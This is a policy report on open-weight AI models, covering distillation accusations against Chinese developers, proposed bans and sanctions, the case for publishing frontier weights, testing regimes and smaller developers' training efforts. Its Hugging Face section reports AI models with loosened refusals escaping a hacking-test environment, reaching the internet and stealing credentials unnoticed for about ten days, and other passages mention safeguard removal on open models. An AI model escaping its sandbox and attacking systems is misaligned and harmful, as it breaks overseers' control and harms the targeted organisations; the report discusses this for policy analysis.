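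Chinese officials have rejected earlier accusations of this kind. In 2025 an embassy spokesman called a House committee's claims about DeepSeek "groundless", according to The Washington Times (2025).

Some of the agencies' details are inconsistent. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But R1 came out in January 2025, months before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have been referring to later updates of DeepSeek's models, or may have combined several campaigns into one list. Either way, the list doesn't reliably show which models DeepSeek used to train the original R1. The agencies also list OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, but anyone can download that model, so Moonshot didn't need deception to use it.

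Timing is also a problem for the claim about K3. Moonshot could use Fable 5 for only three days before Anthropic switched it off in June, and then for a few weeks at most before K3's launch on 16 July. Pre-training a model of K3's size takes months, so Fable 5 can have contributed very little to it. Fable 5 could have contributed to the end of post-training, where a small amount of good data can make a difference. Moonshot might also have had earlier access, since Lambert mentions that outsiders got into Claude Mythos during its most restricted trial. Timing is not a problem for the claim about K3.1 Pro, which came out in October.

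Chinese developers have probably distilled American models on a large scale. The companies that run those models can see the requests and say this has happened, and three agencies agree. But the public evidence doesn't show how much of K3's ability came from Fable 5, or whether Moonshot could have made an equally good model without it.

### How much distillation can transfer

Distillation uses little text compared with pre-training. Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, and five billion tokens of Fable 5's answers would be about 0.03% of that. At Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, they would cost $250,000. The agencies call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training-cost figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. They have a point, but at prices like these the omitted cost is small compared with what DeepSeek must have spent on experiments.

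A few billion tokens from a stronger model can still be worth far more than they cost, because post-training requires examples of difficult work done well, such as a long programming job with all its intermediate steps. To produce these by trial and error, a developer has to run a model many times on each task and discard most attempts. The stronger model can provide a good example on the first or second try. It can also grade the attempts of the model being trained, which helps with tasks that have no simple right answer.

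Distillation improves some abilities more than others. A student model can learn a method of solving mathematics problems from examples, but not facts that never appear in them. This would explain why DeepSeek's small distilled model nearly matched R1 at mathematics but fell far behind it on difficult science questions. A student also needs enough ability from expensive pre-training to make use of the examples, so no amount of Claude's text would turn a weak model into K3.

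Epoch AI's guess that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad abilities several-fold, but not tenfold, is about the best public estimate available. If the saving for K3 was threefold, matching it without distillation would have taken about 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 9.7 × 10²⁴, counting only the lower estimate for pre-training. Under the earlier cost assumptions, that would cost between $35 million and $160 million. Moonshot could raise that much, but it would have more trouble getting three times as many chips.

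Chip controls and limits on distillation strengthen each other, because a developer that can no longer train on a stronger model's answers needs more computing power just as it becomes harder to get. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported in November that Chinese developers faced both at once. The agencies advise American companies to share information about suspicious accounts and to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. Honest customers whose accounts look suspicious could also get worse answers.

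Such measures probably can't end distillation. A company that sells answers to millions of customers can't easily tell which of them will use the answers to train a model, especially when the requests come through resellers. Chinese developers can also distill each other's open models, though none of these works as well for this purpose as the best closed ones.

Congress could add penalties through the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a House bill introduced by Representative Bill Huizenga. The bill targets foreign companies that extract abilities from American models, according to PixelMind AI's *Congress Pushes to Sanction Chinese Firms Stealing American AI Models*. Such a law would have to distinguish theft from ordinary use, and evidence as confused as the list for R1 would be a poor basis for penalties.

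### American companies that use Chinese models

On 20 November the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the CCP published *Beijing's AI Playbook*. The report compares Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. In the foreword, the chairs recall that Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment.

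The report is most useful for its examples. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises what three American companies told the investigators or had already published:

- **Airbnb** runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
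- **Anysphere**, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one of Moonshot's. The public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the original.
- **DoorDash** has approved and put to use 25 families of Chinese models, each costing at least $5,000 in computing and running costs.

Chinese models also made up 41% of downloads over the past year on the leading site for open models. That figure counts tests and automatic copies as well as serious use, so it doesn't measure how much American business depends on Chinese models. Spending figures don't either, because Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the committees acknowledge that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China.

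The comparison with Huawei is weaker than the chairs suggest. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch models for most other uses almost immediately. No carrier could replace its radio towers that fast. A published model also keeps working if its developer goes bankrupt or falls out with the US government, although it will slowly become outdated.

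The chairs have a better case on security. They cite researchers who found that some Chinese models write less secure code when a request mentions a politically sensitive subject. A company can test for this, but it may not know which subjects to try. They also cite an experiment in which testers reduced the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. This is a serious problem, but it comes from publishing the weights, wherever the developer is based, and keeping the model out of DoorDash would not fix it.

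Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) reports that Chinese industry experts called the investigation political and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, but the warning about costs is plausible. The chairs themselves found that no American open-weight model offered the price and performance the market wanted. In the most recent independent ranking they looked at, the best American one came tenth, behind six Chinese models.

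### How a ban on use could work

The report makes 12 recommendations, also covered in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The strictest would bar Chinese models from federal computer systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, such as power and water, though agencies could grant narrow exceptions. Another would create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components in a product. The chairs did not recommend a general ban on downloading or using Chinese models.

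The government can discourage the use of Chinese models through its purchasing rules, without blocking downloads. It can refuse to buy a product unless the seller certifies that it contains no Chinese model, and a company that lies risks losing its contracts and being prosecuted. Congress took a similar approach to Huawei and ZTE in the defence authorisation act for 2019, which prohibited agencies from buying the companies' equipment and from contracting with businesses that relied on it. Many contractors facing such a rule on Chinese models would probably stop using them altogether, since maintaining a separate system for government work costs money.

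The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill from June 2025, would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies tied to foreign adversaries, according to MeriTalk and *House China panel proposes ban on federal agencies using artificial intelligence tech* (Baksh and Friedman, 2025). MeriTalk describes exceptions that would need approval from Congress and the White House budget office.

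A ban on hosting would affect more people. Most users of the largest open models rent access from a host because they can't afford the hardware. American hosts are few and easy to find. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks. If Congress prohibited them from offering Kimi or GLM, an American start-up would have to rent servers and install the model itself, or use a host abroad. A large bank would probably choose another model. The ban would have little effect on criminals, because they can use stolen accounts, foreign hosts or their own machines. Lambert makes a similar objection to banning the models altogether.

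The harder problem for either ban is deciding what counts as a Chinese model. Composer 2 is an American product built on a Chinese model, which is hard to prove from its answers alone. A distilled model is a harder case, because it may contain none of the original's weights. Thinking Machines, an American developer of open models, used Kimi K2.5 to produce some of its early training data. A rule that covered only unmodified copies would be easy to avoid. The rule could instead cover every model derived from a Chinese one, much as the FRONTIER Act's suspension orders would cover models derived from a suspended one, but it could then exclude some of the American alternatives it was meant to help.

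### Sanctions and the effect on supply

Unlike either ban, sanctions would target the developer and its dealings with Americans. The Treasury had raised the possibility, but by early December it had apparently not sanctioned any of the leading Chinese model developers. If it sanctioned Moonshot, large American hosts could no longer sign or pay for the agreement that K3's licence requires of them, so they would have no legal right to sell access to K3. Sanctions would affect a model under a standard permissive licence less, because hosts can offer it without an agreement with the developer.

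Sanctions might not apply to free downloads of Chinese models. The emergency-powers law behind most American sanctions does not let the President restrict the import of "information or informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked orders against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Whether model weights count as informational materials is about as uncertain as whether they count as speech.

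Limits on use would affect the supply of new models less than a shortage of chips would. Alibaba earns nothing from Airbnb's copy of Qwen, so if Airbnb had to stop using it, Alibaba would lose only some influence and perhaps future cloud customers. Moonshot has more at stake because it earns money from American hosts. Without that income, it would have less reason to publish its next model and might prefer to sell access to a closed one in Asia and the Middle East.

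The two chairs lose control of their committees in January, when Democrats take over the House, but suspicion of Chinese AI is common in both parties. Congress usually passes its annual defence bill in December and often attaches other measures to it, so limits on chips or Chinese models could become law that way. In early December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that they lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

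Any of these restrictions would do less harm if American open models were good enough to replace the Chinese ones, and the chairs' first recommendation is a national effort to build such models. American laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against distillation and other threats. The Manhattan Institute proposes giving it to those that agree to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent tests of the risks. The schedule matters because American releases now come irregularly, and a company can't plan a product around a model that may never have a successor. But the laboratories may not want the protection enough to accept that condition, since one reason they keep even older models closed is that published weights are easy to distil.

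## Should the most capable weights be published at all?

Most very capable models are probably worth publishing, provided someone first tests them with their safeguards removed. The case for withholding weights is strongest when a model would be the first downloadable one to make some grave harm much easier. Disagreements about publication are mostly about how often this will happen, who should check for it, and whether wide access helps attackers more than defenders.

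### The case for withholding weights

A developer that misjudges a model's dangers can't recall published weights or rely on the model's refusals. Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, replies that closed models have a similar weakness wherever a company lets customers fine-tune them. That is true, but the company can monitor those customers and cut them off.

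A company that hosts a model also keeps a record of what attackers ask for. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that this deterred many attackers, because the host could later expose their methods, goals and targets. Saxe believes GLM-5.2 removed that risk because it was the first open model that people widely trusted to carry out long tasks by itself.

Dangerous abilities spread quickly once an open model has them. GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview. But Nathan Lambert replied that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This is weak reassurance, since investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. Still, if GLM-5.3 had made serious attacks easy for thousands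 of people, some sign would probably have appeared.

Publishing a model's weights can also spread abilities that the model doesn't yet have. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. The older model's weights were already public, so another company with enough skill and chips could have attempted the same improvement. A test of GLM-5.2 as released would not have shown what fine-tuning could add.

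The best-documented harm comes from much weaker models, which rules for the most capable weights would not affect. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, cites the Internet Watch Foundation's finding that offenders prefer open image models for making sexual abuse images of children because the models run offline without moderation.

Withholding weights would do little about runaway AI development either, because a ban would leave the frontier laboratories free to carry on. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that the most urgent danger is AI that keeps improving itself until nobody can contain it, and that only those laboratories have the models and computing power for that. Its author works for a company that serves open models, and the argument doesn't address worries about hacking.

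### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems and spent a weekend collecting credentials and moving between groups of servers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff investigating the attack first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events using leading models through commercial services. The services blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

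The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours work that would usually take days. Running it there also kept the attacker's data and the credentials in the log inside the company.

Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) describes an attack on Hugging Face, which at first didn't know which model was responsible. OpenAI later disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack. It had reduced their refusals for an internal test of hacking ability, and they escaped the test environment and reached the internet. OpenAI took about ten days to notice. The law firm concludes that safeguards had restricted Hugging Face while the attacking models ran without them.

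The case is good evidence that defenders need a capable model under their own control. It is weaker evidence that everyone needs the strongest one, because GLM-5.2 was good enough even though AISI found it four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. Hugging Face says the experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. A programme that gave vetted investigators unfiltered access would have solved the blocking problem, but Hugging Face would still have had to send its credentials to someone else.

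Such programmes also leave people out. The programmer who blogs as antirez points out that volunteers outside them who maintain open-source software miss bugs they could otherwise find, while determined attackers will get access to strong models somehow. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview did help its chosen partners find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Publishing the weights would let many more people look for flaws, including attackers.

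Whether defenders gain more than attackers probably depends on the kind of harm. A software company can fix a flaw and send customers the correction within days, though many will install it late. In biology, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that a capable model could help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while even the best defence would take years to put in place. But dangerous biological knowledge may be easier to keep out of a model than hacking skills. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* suggests that much of this knowledge comes from particular documents, which developers can remove before training, and cites early experiments in which this left unrelated abilities intact. Hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, which may be why K3.1 Pro stayed good at it even though Moonshot cut some of the training data.

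Open weights also help outside researchers. According to Thinking Machines, researchers learned how shallow models' refusals are only because they could study open weights directly. Such research doesn't always need the most capable weights. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring large laboratories to publish small "analog" models, distilled from their biggest closed models and trained in similar ways. The laboratories would pay, and small developers would have no new duties. But a small model may lack the behaviour that makes the large one dangerous, so the proposal would help research on methods more than it would help check a particular frontier model.

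### Privacy, independence and power

Some users can't send their data to anyone. Mishcon de Reya mentions legally privileged documents, classified material and work that needs an audit trail for a court or regulator. It adds that commercial services regularly refuse security testers' requests, even when the testers have written permission from the system's owner. These are good reasons to have open models, but most of this work needs a reliable model rather than the most capable one.

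Foreign governments and companies have a further reason to want weights of their own. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* points out that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the American directive that led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5. A company in São Paulo that had built a product on Fable 5 had to find another model, but neither Washington nor Beijing could switch off a copy of GLM-5.2 running on the company's own servers.

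Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, notes that only 39 countries host public cloud regions and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's large AI clusters, and China has about 15%. For most other countries, he argues, adapting published weights is one of the few practical ways to have AI under their own control. He expects restrictions to push users towards smuggled hardware, offshore providers and unsupervised tools.

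This argument is weaker at the frontier because a country without advanced chips can't run Kimi K3 either. Such a country gains more from a smaller model that fits on the servers it has. A middle-sized power with some good chips gains more from K3, but it still depends on Moonshot for the next version.

The most important argument for publishing the weights may be that it prevents power from becoming concentrated. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change calls this the clearest case for openness, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). David Sacks has made a similar point against Amodei, saying that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize," *Fortune* (2026) reported.

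Publishing weights limits what a few companies can charge and whom they can refuse, but it doesn't give anyone more chips. A company with a million chips can run far more copies of K3 than a university with 64, and it may also keep a better model for itself. Open weights therefore weaken companies that sell access to AI more than they weaken whoever owns the largest data centres.

### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

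Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter against broad restrictions, had 77 signatories when it appeared on 24 July 2026, according to PPC Land. It later had about 270, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI. OpenAI's signature is surprising because two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described both companies as warning policymakers about powerful open weights.

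The signatories accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', that outsiders can find flaws in open models, and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. They ask the government to provide computing power for start-ups and researchers, as well as shared data and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions".

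Anthropic didn't sign the letter, and on 27 July it published a reply in which Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous abilities are "a public good". He agreed with the letter about competition and customers' control, and said that a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would not stop criminals. He wants tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for hacking, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

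Amodei rejects the letter's claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders. He thinks the reverse is at least as likely and wants to settle the question by testing.

The practical disagreement is about when to act. The letter favours protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for harm is risky but tolerable with a closed model, because the company can add a filter afterwards. With an open model, thousands of people may already have copies by the time harm is first demonstrated. Amodei has the better argument here, at least for harms as serious as a pandemic.

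His tests would apply equally to open and closed models, but open developers would find them harder to pass. A closed developer whose model fails can add filters and monitoring and try again, while an open developer has to pass without them. That gap reflects a real difference in risk. But a mandatory test needs a consequence for failure, and for open weights the obvious one is a ban on publishing them. Anthropic's policy would therefore prohibit some open releases, though not open models as a category.

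Critics call this regulatory capture, the use of regulation by established companies to keep out competitors. Anthropic stands to gain if fewer strong models are free, but signatories such as Nvidia and Microsoft gain when people run open ones. Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow. Whether a particular model is dangerous doesn't depend on these motives.

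In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, studied whether to restrict open weights and found too little evidence to justify it. It recommended collecting evidence, evaluating it and being ready to act if the risks grew. It also proposed judging open models by marginal risk, the danger they add to what people can already do with closed models and other technology. This advice was sensible when open models were poor at hacking. Under it, GLM-5.3 would be a reason to re-examine the question, though not necessarily to restrict anything.

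### Who could afford the tests

Mishcon de Reya thinks a rich laboratory could handle mandatory testing more easily than a small open-source team. It considers Amodei's exemption for less capable models the right structure, but doesn't want AI companies to set the threshold alone. The exemption would protect most small developers, but a small team that cheaply trained an unusually good model would have to pay for tests designed for much larger companies.

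Thinking Machines tested Inkling and its smaller version thoroughly before publishing them. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned copies of the models to comply with harmful requests. These copies were no more dangerous than existing open models, so the company judged that publication would add little risk.

The computing for such tests is affordable. If testers used 1% of a model's pre-training compute to bring out its most dangerous abilities, the cost assumptions used earlier imply a bill of $120,000 to $540,000 for K3, taking the lower estimate of its compute, and $12,000 to $56,000 for a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. Expertise is a bigger obstacle, because specialists in biological weapons don't charge less to test a small model. Public bodies such as AISI and CAISI, which already test open models after release, could test small developers'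 models beforehand at taxpayers' expense. Delay would then be the main burden on small developers. Sacks objects to a testing agency partly for this reason, since he expects it to create long queues, and he also says China will not accept the same constraints.

Amodei says testing would have to be global to be effective. If only the United States tested open models, American developers would bear the cost while anyone could still download an untested Chinese model of similar strength. He thinks China might cooperate, at least on preventing biological weapons.

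A standard based on added risk can fail in a different way, by missing danger that builds up over many releases. Developers behind the frontier can pass easily by pointing to a similar model that is already public. If each new release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, ten releases can add up to a large increase without any developer failing the test. Regulators would need to compare new models with a fixed baseline as well as with the latest release.

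### Releasing in stages

Between a closed service and a public download, a developer can widen access gradually. Thinking Machines describes several possible stages:

- Selected defenders use the model through a monitored service.
- Vetted defenders fine-tune it on the developer's servers.
- Vetted safety researchers study the weights themselves.
- The public uses a monitored service.
- Anyone can download the weights.

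A model doesn't have to go through the stages in this order or reach the last one. Hosted fine-tuning is an attractive compromise because customers can adapt the model and the developer can still cut them off. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it has a commercial reason to recommend this approach.

Özcan and colleagues suggest limiting downloads of the riskiest useful models to verified researchers, much as UK Biobank does with medical data. They accept that somebody has to pay for the checks, monitoring and infrastructure. A company with a hosted service already has most of this, but a university group that only wants to post a file would need a cloud company or a public laboratory to run the programme. One dishonest or careless researcher could also make the downloaded weights public, a risk that a hosted service avoids. The antirez objection applies here too, because a volunteer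 without an institution is hard to verify and may maintain the software that needs fixing.

A simpler option is to delay publishing the weights. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and published the weights within a few weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), selected security partners used the model in controlled environments in the meantime. Abdullahi reported that Z.ai launched a public ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects with the announcement. An expert at Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

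The benefit depends on what defenders do with the time. Volunteers may not be able to fix nine flaws per project in a few weeks, and users then need time to install the fixes. But a longer delay hurts the developer more. If a model stays competitive for six months, a one-month delay uses up a sixth of that time. Z.ai can sell access while it waits, but a developer that offers only a download gets neither revenue nor users until the delay ends. Still, small developers can nearly always comply with a short, fixed delay, and it burdens them less than the other proposals here. An open-ended delay would be much harder for them, because a small company can't raise money for a release that might never happen.

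### Safe harbours

The Manhattan Institute proposes a legal safe harbour that would protect companies from antitrust liability if they regularly release open models. Large laboratories would bear the cost, because hosts would compete to serve the published models at close to the cost of computing. Small developers would have nothing to comply with and could build on the models. The proposal would also serve the aim of Hedlin, who wants Washington to make safer American open models a national priority so that the world doesn't build on Chinese ones. It would do little for small companies that want to publish their own models, because they rarely need antitrust protection.

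Protection from lawsuits would help small developers more. Mishcon de Reya says there is no precedent on whether a company would be negligent if its open model later enabled a large attack. A large company can tolerate that uncertainty, but one lawsuit could put a start-up out of business. A law could protect any developer that passed approved tests, published the results and waited a set time before releasing the weights. Victims would then lose the chance to sue a developer that had followed the rules. The tests would have to be rigorous, or the law would reward companies for passing easy ones. Lawmakers could limit the protection to non-commercial research, but that would leave out most start-ups.

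### Rules for hosts and users

Governments can also leave publication unregulated and regulate the people who run the models. Gomes points to the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, under which a company that sells a product containing a modified model can be liable for damage the product causes. The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A volunteer project would therefore be fairly safe from liability, though weights under a licence like K3's might not count as open source.

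Hosts could check who their customers are, look for signs of attacks and close accounts. They would pay for this and pass most of the cost on to customers, while a small developer that only publishes weights would have nothing extra to do. The burden could still drive small hosts out of business and leave the market to the large cloud companies.

As Gomes acknowledges, liability doesn't deter people who misuse a model on their own machines for noncommercial purposes. He would add chips that can prove what they are running and limit unapproved work. But the chips people already own can't do this, and a system that reports what computers are doing needs strong civil liberties protections.

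Rules for hosts work best when a model is too big for most people to run, so they offer less protection as hardware improves. A reader of Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether a small organisation could have done the same investigation without a large server. Another reader replied that four of Nvidia's Spark desktop computers were enough to run GLM-5.2. An attacker could buy the same hardware, and no host would see what they were doing.

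## Can small and independent developers still train near the frontier?

Some developers outside the largest companies still train models from scratch that trail the best closed ones by about seven months. Reflection AI, an American start-up that released its first model in October 2026, has come closest, but it is not small. It has agreed to pay $150 million a month for chips. A developer with a few million dollars can also train a large model, but the model will be further behind unless the developer starts from someone else's weights.

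### Who trains from scratch

The developers in the table all did their own pre-training. The compute figures use the 6ND formula and leave out post-training.

| Model | Developer | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Ai2, an American non-profit | November 2025 | 32 billion | nearly 6 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Trinity Large | Arcee, an American start-up | January 2026 | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
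| K2-Horizon (largest) | A public university in Abu Dhabi | September 2026 | 23.6 billion | 15 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Beam | Reflection AI | October 2026 | 23 billion | 24 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public institutions | September 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

All five are licensed under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence. The lower estimate of Kimi K3's pre-training compute is about three times Beam's. Grok 4's training run, the largest Epoch AI knows of, used about 150 times as much compute as Beam's pre-training.

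Apertus shows that training compute can be a poor guide to capability. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained it with about twice the compute of Kimi K2, yet it performs roughly like open models from 2024. Like Llama 3.1 405B, it uses all its parameters on every token. Its makers also left out text whose owners had asked AI developers not to use it, and used little of the reinforcement learning that has driven recent progress. They achieved their aim of building a model that a public body could use with a clear conscience, but it was never near the frontier.

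Arcee is the best example of what a small company can do. It trained Trinity Large on 2,048 of NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra chips. According to The Decoder, Arcee's technical report puts the base model (before post-training) about level with GLM-4.5, a Chinese open model released six months earlier with more active parameters. Arcee says the whole effort cost about $20 million, including three smaller models, data and staff pay. Under the cost assumptions used earlier, pre-training Trinity Large accounted for $1.6 million to $7 million of that.

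Mistral AI, in France, has much more money. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, and that December it released Mistral Large 3, a model with 41 billion active parameters. It trained the model from scratch on 3,000 H200 chips but hasn't published how many tokens it used. If the run took three months, it used between 3.5 and 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in the same range as the models in the table.

Ai2, by contrast, has lately turned to smaller models. Its flagship is still the Olmo 3 family, which Ai2's *Olmo 3* presents with the data and the full record of its training. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, describes language models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters for studying how models learn on modest compute. Researchers need such models, but Ai2 isn't using them to compete with Moonshot.

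These developers can lower each other's training costs by sharing data. *K2-Horizon* released its training data, including about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, along with the methods used to produce that text. Other developers can download the text instead of generating their own. Generating that much with a model of 30 billion active parameters would take about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly half of what Arcee used to pre-train Trinity Large.

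### Reflection AI's Beam

Beam is the most ambitious of these projects. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Reflection AI debuts open-source Beam model with 501B parameters* that Reflection first trained a small prototype and then a series of larger ones. Pre-training the final version took 6,144 chips and just under four weeks. Marshall (2026) reports in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that the reinforcement learning that followed ran for another four weeks on 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, during which the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks.

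Beam's pre-training alone appears to fall well below 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold for the European Union's stricter duties, but reinforcement learning could push its total past that. If the chips are about as fast as B200s, running 10,500 of them at full speed for four weeks would use 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Reinforcement learning runs far below full speed because generating text leaves much of each chip idle, but Beam's total would still pass the threshold if the chips averaged more than about 12% of full speed.

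The two stages used about 11 million chip-hours, which would cost $34 million at $3 an hour. Over the same two months, Reflection's main chip contract would have cost $300 million at the full rate. The contract is with SpaceXAI and runs from July 2026 through 2029, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). The comparison is rough because the hourly price is an assumption, but it fits the pattern at other companies, where the final run takes roughly 10% to 20% of research computing. A competitor could copy Beam for $34 million only if it got everything right the first time.

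Reflection can afford this because investors valued it at $25 billion before it had released anything. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports a second chip deal worth $1 billion and agreements to supply the US Departments of Energy and War. Reflection is independent in that no larger company owns it, but Nvidia has invested in it, and its main compute provider also makes Grok, a closed competitor.

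Reflection AI released Beam's weights along with fine-tuning code, compressed versions of the model, and tools for checking how a customer's changes affect the model's safeguards (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*). That is more than most open-weight developers release, but nobody outside Reflection could use it to repeat the pre-training.

### How far behind they are

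Beam scored about the same as GLM-5.2 on tests that Reflection ran itself. When GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, it matched a score that a closed model had reached in early March. If Beam is as good as GLM-5.2, it was about seven months behind the frontier when its weights came out in mid-October, and also behind the best open models, since Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 had been released in the meantime.

An efficient model can find plenty of customers even when it is seven months behind, and Reflection is selling Beam mostly on cost. During reinforcement learning, the company penalised the model for using more tokens than it needed. Its chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, told Marshall that a careless version of this teaches a model to stop solving the task, because giving up uses the fewest tokens. He said that with enough practice, the model learns to be both brief and correct. 24/7 Wall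 St.'s *Reflection's Beam model draws an independent token-efficiency verdict* (2026) reported that Artificial Analysis, based on early results, expected Beam to be among the most token-efficient open models for its level of ability.

Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, gave the largest K2-Horizon model a score of 47 in September, up 30 points on its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). GLM-5.2 had scored 51 in June. Unless the index changed in between, K2-Horizon was therefore at least six months behind the closed models, and probably more. This is a remarkable result for a university that publishes everything.

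These figures may overstate how close the independents are to the frontier. In late October, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index so that 60% of it rests on tests with private questions or answers, and the best closed model's lead over the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet public, scored 46. The best models with public weights, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, scored 32. A model on a par with GLM-5.2 would presumably score even lower. On the new test of scientific work at a command line, most open-weight models scored under 10%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

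### Starting from someone else's weights

A developer can skip pre-training by starting from another company's base model. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, made INTELLECT-3 in late 2025 by training one of Z.ai's base models with reinforcement learning on 512 H200 chips. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues report in *INTELLECT-3* that the model, which has 12 billion active parameters, beat many larger models in mathematics, programming and science. They published their training software along with the model.

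Thomson Reuters, the information company, has taken the idea further. Its *Thomson technical report* describes how at most three dozen engineers and scientists, with never more than 368 B200 chips, built models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6. The report argues that building on existing models in this way avoids the waste of training from scratch and the superficiality of ordinary fine-tuning, and that far more institutions could reach frontier performance than people think.

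The claim is half right. In three months, 368 B200s can perform roughly 1 to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about what Ai2 or Arcee used for pre-training, and Thomson Reuters could use all of that to improve a model that was already good. But the report also presents its models as a way to "AI sovereignty", which is harder to accept when every one of them was built on a model downloaded from Alibaba. The company owns its copies permanently, but it doesn't own the means of making the next base model. INTELLECT-3 depends on Z.ai in the same way.

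### Training spread over many sites

Some developers hope to avoid needing a large data centre by linking chips in many places. The obstacle is the amount of data the chips must exchange. In an ordinary run, groups of chips process different text, work out how the weights should change, and average their results before the next step. For a model with 73 billion parameters, each group has to send about 145 gigabytes at every step. This is quick inside a data centre, but it would take more than three hours at 100 megabits a second, roughly the speed of a good home connection. A training run has many thousands of steps.

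A family of methods called DiLoCo, which Google researchers introduced in 2023, cuts the traffic by making the exchanges both rarer and smaller. Training works like this:

1. Each site gets a full copy of the model and its own share of the text.
2. It trains alone for a while, say 30 steps.
3. It works out how far its weights have moved since the start of the round, and compresses that update. What it leaves out, it can add to the next one.
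4. The sites average their updates, and all begin the next round from the same new weights.

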